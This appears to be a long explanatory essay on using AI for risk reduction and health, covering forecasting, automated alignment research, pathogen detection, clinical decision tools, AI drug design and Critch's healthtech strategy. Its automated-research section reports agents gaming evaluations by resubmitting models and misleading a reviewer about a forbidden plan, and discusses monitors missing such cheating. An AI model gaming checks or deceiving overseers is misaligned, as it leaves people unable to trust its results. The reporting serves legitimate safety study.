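Intelligence agencies had access to good forecasts long before AI could produce them. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovation in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed national security professionals about why the US intelligence community had not made regular use of prediction markets and polls, which often beat traditional analysis. The main barriers included bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of the platforms.

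People who believe in forecasting also have trouble using it. *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, by someone who has worked on forecasting projects, says that organisations in the effective altruism movement champion the method but struggle to use it for their own grants. This is one person's experience, though it fits with the interviews. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI startup Preseen, also suggests that using forecasts may now be harder than producing them.

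AI removes some of the practical obstacles to using forecasts. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch can produce one in ten minutes for a few dollars. An official can now ask fifty follow-up questions in an afternoon. Some organisations have started buying AI forecasts, and The Straits Times reports that the startup Mantic has worked for the British government. But a lower price does little to persuade officials who avoid forecasts because the results might embarrass their department.

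A team that wants forecasts to reduce risk should probably start by choosing one decision for them to inform. It could ask a health agency to agree in advance to double its testing whenever the estimated chance of a serious outbreak passes 10%. After a year, the team would know how often the agency kept to the agreement, which would be better evidence of lower risk than another win in a forecasting tournament.

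### Automated safety research

Adoption is much less of a problem for AI that does safety research, because the companies that build frontier models would be its first users. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope such AI could turn alignment from a problem nobody can solve in time into one that can be solved by paying for enough computing power. That would require safety research to keep pace with capabilities research, which AI is already speeding up.

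*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a direct test, run in August, in which AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 were given ten known failures to fix one at a time in small models of roughly two to seven billion parameters. The failures included deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and helping with disguised harmful requests.

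Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the earlier research, choose a training method, describe it in a short paper before seeing any results, and train the model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks, whose test questions the agents never saw. For each benchmark it calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

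share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (best possible score − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 70% on a test has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. The program combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't win by excelling at one test and ignoring the rest. It also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

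For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on an extra benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the repaired models did better in almost every case.

The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the humans worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human $150. But the contest was uneven, because the humans couldn't see a result and try again, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison.

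In another experiment, the researchers asked a somewhat weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to repair an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the repaired version scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. This is closer to the situation that matters, in which people use today's AI to make its successor safe. But the audit covered only the same ten failures, and the early version had already had some safety-related training.

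### Evidence that shares a flaw

These results show that the agents can fix a failure once somebody has built good tests for it, but they provide much less evidence about failures that nobody has thought to test for. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, so success depends heavily on people choosing the right set of tests.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute expect the most serious mistakes to occur when people combine many results into one judgement that a new model is safe. They argue that these mistakes could be catastrophic even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Developers can't release a powerful model to find out whether it is dangerous, so they have to rely on indirect tests, which may all be wrong for the same reason.

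Suppose five tests each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about 1 time in 3,000 (0.2⁵), but if they all depend on the same false assumption, they will miss it together 20% of the time. A developer who wrongly thinks the tests are independent will underestimate the chance that all five miss the model by a factor of about 600.

Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be harder to notice when AI agents do the research. Agents with the same training are likely to make the same mistakes. Training them to please human reviewers leaves mainly the errors that reviewers miss. An agent may also make mistakes that no human would, such as giving a test file a name that lets the model recognize it as a test.

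The August study contains some signs of this. Of the agents' methods for addressing the tendency to agree with users' false beliefs, 98% relied on the same basic approach. If that approach has a hidden weakness, repeated successes won't reveal it. An AI monitor also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the suspected cases, so the count may leave out cheating that it would fail to recognise.

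Safety research may also fall behind because its ideas can take longer to test. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, so each attempted fix would take far longer to check. Capabilities research gets feedback more easily, so the same AI agents could speed it up more.

A team outside the AI companies can still contribute here without training a large model. It could address the step most likely to fail by building tests for failures that don't have any yet, or by trying to break the agents' best methods in ways their makers didn't plan for.

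### Detecting and screening for pathogens

Biological defences can stop an attack before it starts or catch it early. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious orders. If a pathogen spreads anyway, a detection system may find it before doctors do. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt include both in their list of tools, but they make an argument about what AI could do and report no results from systems in use.

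Early detection is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If the number of infected people doubles every three and a half days, it doubles four times in two weeks, so an alarm two weeks earlier comes when one sixteenth as many people are infected, such as 500 instead of 8,000. Tracing the contacts of 500 people is possible, but it is much harder for 8,000. The earlier alarm doesn't help, though, if the health authority spends those two weeks confirming it and deciding what to do.

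The authority may have good reasons to hesitate. Twelve sites that each send one sample a day produce 4,380 samples a year. If the software wrongly flags 1% of them, the authority gets about 44 false alarms a year. If a dangerous new pathogen appeared once in ten years, it would arrive after more than 400 false alarms, and few people would still take the warning seriously. Cutting the error rate to 0.01% would leave about four false alarms in the decade. AI could help the detection system most by reducing these errors through better distinguishing harmless relatives of known viruses from something new.

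Even a believable alarm helps only if people respond well. Buterin complains that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months because most buildings already filter their air and about 60% of people take simple precautions when a pocket tester detects the virus. Much of that protection doesn't depend on one agency making the right decision quickly. For the same reason, the detection team could send its alarms to hospitals, airports and employers as well as to the national authority.

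If 80% of DNA suppliers screen their orders, screening will stop fewer than 80% of determined attackers, because they can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. It would still stop careless attackers and make determined ones spend more time searching. Giving free, simple screening software to suppliers that don't screen may therefore add more protection than improving the algorithm for those that do.

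Laws could encourage adoption. Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A laboratory with automated DNA machines would then have a financial reason to secure them. The rule wouldn't cover a customer who lies about an ordinary order, so lawmakers would also have to require screening.

A team can test most of the technical steps directly. It can add harmless organisms to sewage samples without telling the analysts, or place fake orders with suppliers who have agreed to the test, and count how many the software detects. To learn whether the system lowers risk, the team has to track what people do next, which it can do during ordinary outbreaks. If the network detects a flu wave ten days before clinics do but the city's hospitals add staff no earlier than usual, the team would do more good by working with the hospitals than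 by buying another sequencer.

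## Healthcare applications judged by the people they help

The simplest argument for medical AI is that it saves lives and reduces suffering. This argument for the clinic tool doesn't require a view on AI takeover, because the tool can cure a child's pneumonia in 2027 whatever happens in 2031.

Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who sees patients on her own, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She says that on any other day she would have missed it and the child would have gone home. She credits AI Consult, a tool that double-checks her work. A specialist confirmed that the boy had a heart defect and started him on medication.

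To compare projects on these grounds, a team needs to know how many people each would help, how much they would gain and how soon.

### Timelines in a health budget

Cook's 2022 model, which shifts some money from slow interventions to fast ones when AI may come soon, also allows for advance warning. In his main example, funders have a 50% chance of learning a year ahead that AGI is coming, and if they do, they spend all their remaining money on fast help such as pain relief. He suggested that funders consider preparing organisations that could spend large sums at short notice.

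One reader thought Cook's idea was close to parody, because a funder who believed that AI was about to transform the world would surely spend the money on preparing for it. Cook accepted that this was fair, but expected his idea to seem more reasonable as AGI came closer. The objection is strong against a funder who can support anything, but a health ministry, or a foundation whose donors gave money for medicine, may still have to choose between fast and slow ways of helping patients.

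Someone who works for the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that funds bednets, said AGI timelines don't matter to their daily work. Their job is to make net distributions more efficient and transparent, and AGI can't help with that yet. They follow vaccines, gene drives and new insecticides closely, because those could change what the charity does. They think the right thing to do until AGI arrives is to keep protecting people from malaria.

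This is compatible with Cook's argument, which is about which work to fund. A bednet protects a child from the first night, so an early arrival of transformative AI would reduce its value only a little. Deworming would lose more, since much of its benefit comes later. A funder who took timelines seriously might therefore move money from deworming to bednets, but the bednet worker's job would stay the same.

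### Keeping people alive until better treatment exists

Another of Cook's readers pointed out that if aligned superintelligence arrives soon, a measure that only postpones a death may end up saving a life. HIV therapy that costs too much to provide for a lifetime might be worth providing for one year. Bednets that wear out after a year might also be worth providing if they were a lot cheaper. The reader found it hard to think of good examples and hadn't looked at actual costs.

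Suppose a treatment gives a patient two more years of life, and there is a 5% chance that a cure worth another 20 years reaches her in that time. Her expected gain rises from 2 years to 3 (2 + 0.05 × 20). Ord's curve puts about 9% of its probability on each two-year stretch between 2031 and 2038. The transition would also have to go well and the cure reach her quickly, so 5% is fairly optimistic on his forecast. Kokotajlo's March curve puts about 17% on a two-year stretch between 2029 and 2033, which would roughly double the expected gain from the cure.

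The bonus matters most for people who are close to death from a disease that better science could cure. It adds less to the case for extending a healthy 20-year-old's life from 80 to 82, since she would probably live to see the new treatments anyway.

Planning on a cure can also harm patients. Suppose HIV treatment costs $300 a year, or $9,000 for 30 years and $1,500 for five. A funder who expects a cure within five years might enrol six times as many patients with the same money. But Ord gives an 80% chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by then, and without a cure those patients would run out of medicine in the sixth year. The funder can safely enrol the extra patients only if somebody has agreed to pay for their treatment if the cure is late.

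### Advice in the clinic

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care. In low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions are among people who had already used the health system, so better decisions in the clinic could save many lives.

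AI Consult works inside the electronic records of Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers type their notes as usual, and a language model reads them and offers unprompted advice on diagnosis and treatment. In a study of about 40,000 visits, Robert Korom of Penda Health and colleagues found that clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) estimates that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone.

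Fewer errors don't necessarily mean healthier patients, so Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a randomised trial (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They gave the tool to 52 clinical officers and withheld it from 51 others at 16 Penda clinics. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients, and experts then judged which patients' treatment had failed within 14 days.

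Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment may have changed the result so much because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the other group's. The adjusted estimate corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

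The trial makes a large short-term benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one. Treatment failed for only about 20 in 1,000 patients without AI, so even a perfect tool could have prevented only those failures. Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting modest differences in rarer events, such as deaths, would take a trial of more than 100,000 patients. Penda already audits its clinicians regularly, so a less well-run clinic might gain more.

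The tool did improve the notes. Reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group's records. But much of the advice had no effect on what clinicians did. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases with the most serious kind of alert and judged 92% of the AI's responses mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases and rejected it in 23%. The panel thought the clinician's decision whether to follow it was justified in only 28%. A better way of presenting the advice might therefore help more than a more accurate model.

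Even a small benefit could be worth the price, because running the model cost about $0.04 per patient. If it prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, the model fees come to $8 per failure prevented. Patients in the AI group also spent about $0.15 less on antibiotics. These figures exclude the cost of building the software, training staff and maintaining the system.

A clinic can start using such a tool within months, but gathering evidence takes longer. Agweyu and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and much better models were available by the time they published in 2026. A team that waits for a full trial of every version will always be testing an old one. It could instead give each new version to a random half of its clinicians first, so that ordinary use keeps producing evidence.

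### Reading mammograms

AI can also help patients by doing part of a scarce specialist's work. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's breast cancer screening. According to Lund University, an AI system in the Swedish MASAI trial scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two should read it. The system also marked suspicious areas. Early results showed 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers found, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

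Detecting more cancers isn't always a benefit, because screening can find tumours that would never have harmed anyone. The main test was therefore the number of *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported results for 105,934 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

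That is a ratio of 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if the upper end of that interval was below 1.20, which it was. The result doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms.

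The first woman joined the trial in April 2021, almost five years before the main result appeared. Faster computers could not have removed the two-year wait to see which cancers screening had missed. But women in the AI group had the benefit of the system from the first day, so the wait for evidence did not delay their care.

### Designing a drug

Rentosertib is the most advanced test of AI drug design with results in patients. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, the protein TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue stiffens the lungs. Patients typically survive two to four years after diagnosis, and existing drugs only slow the decline.

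The company identified the target at the end of 2019 and, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, had a molecule ready for the tests that precede human trials roughly 18 months later. A phase 1 trial then checked the molecule's safety in 78 healthy people.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the phase 2a trial, which treated 71 patients in China for 12 weeks. Three groups took different doses and a fourth took a placebo. The main outcome was safety, and side effects were about equally common in all four groups. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* mentions rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

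The researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that this rose by an average of 98.4 mL among patients who took the highest daily dose all at once, and fell by 20.3 mL among those on placebo. The result is promising, but each group had only about 18 people, and nobody yet knows whether the improvement lasts or helps patients live longer.

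Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico skipped the usual larger phase 2b trial in China. In July 2026 it launched a phase 3 trial, which will give 320 patients the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the company expects to enrol the last patient in November 2028, see results in December 2029 and win approval in September 2030. A typical IPF patient diagnosed today may die before then.

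| | AI Consult | MASAI screening | Rentosertib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest trial with results | 9,691 patients, 14 days | 105,934 women, two years | 71 patients, 12 weeks |
| Main finding | No clear change in treatment failures | No worse on interval cancers, and more cancers found | Acceptable safety, and an early sign of better breathing |
| When ordinary patients can use it | Within months of setting it up | Once a screening programme adopts it | Late 2030 at the earliest |
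| When the benefit appears | Days for an infection, years for blood pressure | Often years after the scan | Within months of treatment, if it works |

A tool can reach people quickly but benefit them only years later. If a scan in 2027 finds a tumour that would otherwise have killed a woman in 2034, the benefit comes in 2034. By then, better treatment might have saved her without the scan, or a catastrophe might have killed her anyway. Likewise, a team that expects transformative AI soon has reason to improve the clinic tool's advice on pneumonia before its advice on blood pressure, because untreated pneumonia can kill within days.

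### Which steps AI can shorten

Insilico's schedule shows how little of a drug's development AI has shortened so far. Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs Insilico, told reporters that after the discovery stage, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". If the company meets its dates, the drug will win approval almost 11 years after the company chose its target. The 18 months of early discovery make up about 14% of that time. Even if AI had produced the molecule in a day, approval would have moved only from September 2030 to March 2029.

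Enrolling patients takes more than half of the phase 3 plan, 28 of the 50 months from launch to approval. The company expects to need about 50 sites, so each would enrol one patient every four to five months. Doubling the number of sites might save 14 months if each recruited at the same rate. The last patient then needs a year of treatment, and observing its effects takes the full year.

| Step | What AI can shorten | What still takes time |
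|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Choosing targets and designing molecules, which takes Insilico 12–18 months instead of the usual 2.5–4 years | Growing cells and running animal tests |
| Recruitment | Choosing sites and matching patients to trials | Finding eligible people who agree to take part |
| Follow-up | Finding early signs that predict the outcome | Waiting for the outcome, at least until those signs are proven |
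| Regulation | Drafting applications, and replacing some tests with simulations if agencies accept them | Changing the rules and reviewing the evidence |
| Delivery | Advising health workers and planning supplies | Paying for treatment, training staff and getting people to change their habits |

### A century of progress in a decade

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to get through these steps much faster. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. By powerful AI he meant something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could direct experiments as well as analyse data.

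Amodei claims that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things. A small number of researchers make most of these discoveries, and they could have made many of them earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. If talent limits the rate of such discoveries, Amodei reasons, a huge supply of AI talent could make them ten times as often. He doubts that AI could achieve a century of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some can't start until others finish.

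He argued that much of the delay in clinical trials comes from testing drugs that barely work. Detecting a small benefit takes a large trial, while a drug that works very well can get through quickly. Covid vaccines received approval in nine months, and he thought about a year per drug would be fast enough for his forecast.

Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replies that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. About 90% of drugs that enter human trials fail, and AI may lower that rate. But testing a good drug still requires recruiting patients and waiting for results.

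Her test case is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. A rat model predicts so well which drugs will work that 83.7% of phase 3 trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage trials, suggesting that better predictions aren't enough to make companies eager to develop these drugs. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion.

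Amodei is still partly right, because a more effective drug can be tested in a smaller trial. If fractures are rare, a trial of a drug that halves them needs between a seventh and an eighth as many people as a trial of one that cuts them by a fifth. That could make recruitment much shorter, but it shortens follow-up less when a disease develops slowly. The Covid vaccine trials could finish quickly partly because so many volunteers were catching the virus, so their speed is a poor guide to trials for diseases that take decades to appear.

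Both want trials to use more *surrogate endpoints*, early measurements that reliably predict an outcome such as a fracture or death. Regulators accept short-term surrogate endpoints for about 92% of blood cancer approvals but only about half of solid tumour approvals. According to a 2015 study that Teslo cites, blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. But researchers have to prove that an early measurement predicts the outcome. For bone density in osteoporosis, this took 12 years, partly because the data were scattered among companies and nobody had much reason to fund the work.

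By June 2026, Amodei was putting more emphasis on the regulatory system. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through it in the US or Europe, and he warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that without reform a flood of AI-designed drugs would "jam or overload" it. He wants agencies to set standards now for accepting AI simulations, surrogate endpoints and *synthetic control arms*, which use existing data in place of some untreated patients. Teslo would rather see more early human trials, started sooner. In Australia, an ethics committee can approve most of these trials without a second scientific review by the regulator, and industry leaders told her that sites there start about twice as fast as in the US.

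In August, Amodei wrote on social media that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they hadn't yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. The news site Transformer noted that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market. His forecast could still be right, because its 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI exists. But it rests on an argument about what limits science, with no completed example to support it.

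The best example of a sudden advance is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which learned from a large public database that biologists had spent decades filling. Nobody has a comparable record of how cancers develop in living people. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* argues that compressing a century of biology would require much faster experiments and better datasets, even for studying single cells.

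Amodei also argued that people usually get to use a medicine once it exists. One reader of another essay on AI's benefits objected that cures for many terrible diseases already exist but don't reach people who can't pay. Bednets support the reader's point, since they are simple to make but charities still have to raise money for them. If AI produces many new medicines, getting them to poor patients may become the slowest step.

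### Fast delivery or shared data

Some people conclude from short timelines that quick delivery should take priority over long medical research programmes. This is a good argument against the team's own drug programme, which, on Kokotajlo's March curve, has only a 27% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives.

The argument is much weaker for research that is almost finished. Rentosertib's planned approval in September 2030 has about a 57% chance of coming before transformative AI on Kokotajlo's curve and 82% on Ord's. If a funder paid for twice as many trial sites and this saved 14 months, those chances would rise to about 68% and 88%. Patients would also get the drug more than a year sooner, assuming it works. The case for new funding depends on how much time a project still needs, which may be less for a programme that began in 2019 than for one starting now.

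Others conclude instead that short timelines make some slow research more valuable. Teslo argues that AI can't become good at predicting which drugs will work without much more data from human trials, and that better AI can't produce those data faster than the trials run. If Amodei is right that AI will produce far more drug candidates, hospitals that can run trials will also be in greater demand.

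Trial data, like the detection system's records, help later AI only if people can get and use them. Transformer quotes the chemist Derek Lowe, who says scientists have piles of data that they don't know how to clean up or categorise. A funder who hopes to help later AI should therefore pay for common formats, consent for reuse and public release, as well as the trial itself.

Amodei's proposals could make trial sites less valuable, since simulations and existing data would replace some trial patients. But checking that a simulation predicts what happens in people still requires trials with good records. Validating surrogate endpoints therefore looks like one of the better slow projects, because any company can use the result. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely should still favour patients who can benefit now.

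The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Both count against a new, private drug programme that doesn't share its data, and can favour a clinic tool that records what happens to its patients. Agweyu and colleagues followed patients for only 14 days, which they say may have been too short to see some of the benefits. If the team asked patients for permission to follow them for several years, it could help them now and learn whether early advice prevented later illness. That would need extra money and staff time, so the team would have to decide whether to serve fewer clinics.

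### What delaying AI costs the sick

If AI could cure most diseases, slowing its development would mean more people die. The journalist Kelsey Piper discussed this objection in 2023, after a critic of a proposed moratorium asked its supporters to think of terminally ill people who couldn't wait. About 150,000 people die every day, and she believes sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent nearly all of those deaths. AI that could do a scientist's work might replace tens of thousands of top medical researchers with hundreds of millions of better ones. Someone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should then think there is a good chance of one within years of such AI being developed.

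Piper's grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought speeding up advanced AI might be their best chance of living more than a few more years. She still wanted the technology to come more slowly, because the risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe seemed too high. Most of her hope lay in people taking the time to learn how to build such systems safely.

About 150,000 people die each day, so a year's delay would lead to at most about 55 million deaths that AI could have prevented, or 0.7% of the people now alive. Counting only those people, this position roughly requires the delay to lower the chance that AI kills everyone by at least 0.7 percentage points. The real toll is probably lower, because testing and delivering treatments would take time even without the delay. But if nobody used the extra year to make AI safer, those deaths would bring no benefit.

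One of Piper's readers suggested slowing only the general models that seem most dangerous and letting medical AI continue. Another replied that an AI as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 was with language would itself threaten civilisation. Exempting medical AI is easier to defend for a system that reads mammograms than for one that designs living things.

Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, has a mutation that gives her roughly a one in four chance of breast cancer. Transformer quotes her as saying she "will wait a little longer for a cure" so that people can approach this new world more carefully. Her view carries weight because waiting could harm her, but she can't consent for patients who would rather take the risk of moving faster.

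Neither woman's argument counts against the clinic tool, which can run on models that already exist. A slowdown would increase the tool's expected value, because patients would depend for longer on the medicine people can provide without transformative AI. It would also increase the expected value of the drug programme, whose chance of reaching patients in time would rise with every year that transformative AI was delayed.

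## Healthcare as a way to keep the economy serving people

The other argument for healthcare is political. AI may one day run an economy that doesn't need people, and a rich health industry would have a commercial reason to keep them alive. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who does AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, made this case in October 2024 in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024). He was already running a health company and thought AGI would most likely arrive before 2030. He told effective altruists that they had focused on technical research and government policy and neglected business.

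### What Critch expected

Critch gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2025 and an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. He gave humanity a 15% chance of surviving the transition.

| Outcome | Critch's probability | When |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out | 35% | 28 of the 35 points before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040 |
| Industries gradually stop serving people, who then die out | 50% | 40 of the 50 points between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050 |
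| Humanity survives | 15% | |

Critch says his AGI forecast comes from years of AI research and from private forecasting practice that he began in 2010, neither of which he could fit into a blog post. Because nobody else can check how he reached his numbers, they help explain why he chose his work but are weaker evidence that he chose well.

On his figures, humanity survives the arrival of AGI in 65 of 100 cases but dies out later in 50 of those 65. Cutting the early risk from 35% to 34% therefore raises the chance of lasting survival by only 0.23 percentage points, because humanity would probably die out later anyway. If humanity survives the arrival of AGI, the later risk is about 77%. Cutting that to 76% raises the chance of lasting survival by 0.65 points, nearly three times as much.

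The result depends heavily on the 77% estimate for the later risk. If it were only 10%, a one-point cut in the early risk would be worth 0.9 points, while a one-point cut in the later risk would still be worth 0.65. Anyone who shares Critch's fear of losing control but doubts the slow danger should probably work on control instead.

### An economy that no longer needs people

Critch divides industries into two groups. The *machine economy* consists of those needed to make and maintain machines, such as mining, materials, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The *human economy* serves people but not machines, and includes healthcare, agriculture, education, entertainment and care for the environment.

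The two overlap today, since a hospital needs steel and electricity. But once AI can do all the work in the machine economy, its industries could supply each other and keep growing while farms and hospitals shrink. People might then die from pollution, resource shortages or war.

Critch expects between 1% and 10% of humanity to go along with this change and gain power from it, until AI replaces and kills them too. He calls their attitude *successionism*, which means accepting that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes. Some successionists care only about their own goals or group, and others think only about their next target. Some think humanity deserves to die, while others would sacrifice it for a future of technologically transformed beings, for an AI they love, or for AI systems they regard as humanity's children. They could work together without telling each other their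 reasons.

After talking to hundreds of colleagues, he thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human extinction for the sake of some other goal. His estimate doesn't come from a survey, and people who say such things to a safety researcher might not act on them.

If he is right, though, research on making AI obedient can't solve the problem, because an obedient AI would carry out a successionist's instructions as faithfully as anyone else's.

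### From a growing business to survival

Critch's plan starts with companies that use today's AI to help patients and grow by doing it well. Their owners then have a financial stake in human survival, because the companies need people as customers. He expects successful companies to press for policies that keep people alive and well, including rules that require human involvement in industry. If countries around the world adopted and kept such policies, machine industries could not displace the ones people depend on.

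*Regulatory capture* usually means an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. Critch wants humanity as a whole to do the same, as a special interest group competing with machines. He thinks this can work only if human industries gain enough from AI by about 2029 to keep pace with machines.

Critch also thinks that products change minds faster than reports do. In his view, ChatGPT did far more to make policymakers aware of AGI than everyone who had written about it before, because people could try it themselves and knew that others had tried it too. A medical product might similarly show people what AI can already do for them. He argues that the more people get from existing models, the less reason they have to gamble on superintelligence to solve their problems.

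Some people object that useful products also support the AI industry. Critch acknowledges this reaction but thinks it draws too harsh a line between humanity and AI. Some capability spillover is hard to avoid because a health company pays AI companies for their models, but the sums can be small, as they were in the trial at Penda's clinics.

### Why healthcare and not farming or schools

Critch would like to see more companies in every part of the human economy, and a fund he advises makes grants to them. He prefers healthcare partly because of how rival countries would react. If either China or the US became much better at education or entertainment, the other might fear propaganda. He expects neither country to be very alarmed if the other got much better healthcare. That seems right for software that prepares patients for appointments, but less so for AI that designs viruses for gene therapy.

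Critch acknowledges that agriculture passes the same test, but he prefers healthcare partly because developers of medical AI have to work out what it means for AI to care for people. For example, a patient may refuse a treatment that would help her, and an AI that serves her has to respect that decision and make sure she understood it. Critch regards this as practical work on alignment that developers can test with real products and users.

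He also hopes that health can be defined in a similar way for cells, people, companies and countries, and that the immune system can show how a society might stay secure without central control. These hopes are much more speculative. His remaining reasons are that good healthcare gives people more healthy years, and that his company may be able to start research on life extension between 2027 and 2030.

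### Why he did not work on control full-time

Critch was still spending one to one and a half days a week on loss of control, through writing, advocacy and philanthropy. He had begun working on it in 2012, when few people did. By 2024 he thought the problem was much more urgent but much less neglected.

He believes he is good at seeing problems five or more years ahead, and wants to prepare for ones others haven't noticed yet, such as the possible disappearance of healthcare in the 2030s. He also finds it odd that people ask only why he doesn't work with AI companies or governments, since that leaves out most of the economy. If humanity fails anyway, he will at least have helped some people with their health.

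Much of this fits the advice that people with different skills should plan for different dates. But Critch's record as a forecaster is not evidence that his remedy will work, because someone can be good at predicting a problem without being good at solving it.

### What became of HealthcareAgents

Critch founded HealthcareAgents with Nick Hay and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to Critch, a patient can hire the company to collect her medical records in one place, research a question about her health and help her prepare questions for her doctor. The staff build their AI tools as they go and don't train AI on sensitive patient data. The patient can have her data deleted afterwards.

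The parent company, Encultured AI, started out as a video game maker, according to *Announcing Encultured AI*, which asked readers not to judge the company by whether it could make the whole world safe on its own. The Org's page *Andrew Critch* lists Critch's role at HealthcareAgents as starting in January 2024.

As of late 2026, there is little public sign that the company has grown large. Encultured AI's undated *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare* offers services mostly to people in the US and lists seven names the company has been trying out in advertisements, including BayesMed and CureWith. That suggests the business is still looking for its market. The form gives no patient or revenue figures.

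Critch also runs theMultiplicity.ai. According to G2's *theMultiplicity.ai*, the service sends a user's question to models from several AI companies and shows where their answers agree and disagree. This could help people judge what AI tells them, but it isn't specific to healthcare.

### Faster ways to die

One reader asked why extinction would come through the economy. AI capable of running every industry without people could probably also design weapons that kill everyone. Even if people kept control of their AI systems, somebody might use such a weapon, deliberately or by accident, long before the economy stopped providing healthcare.

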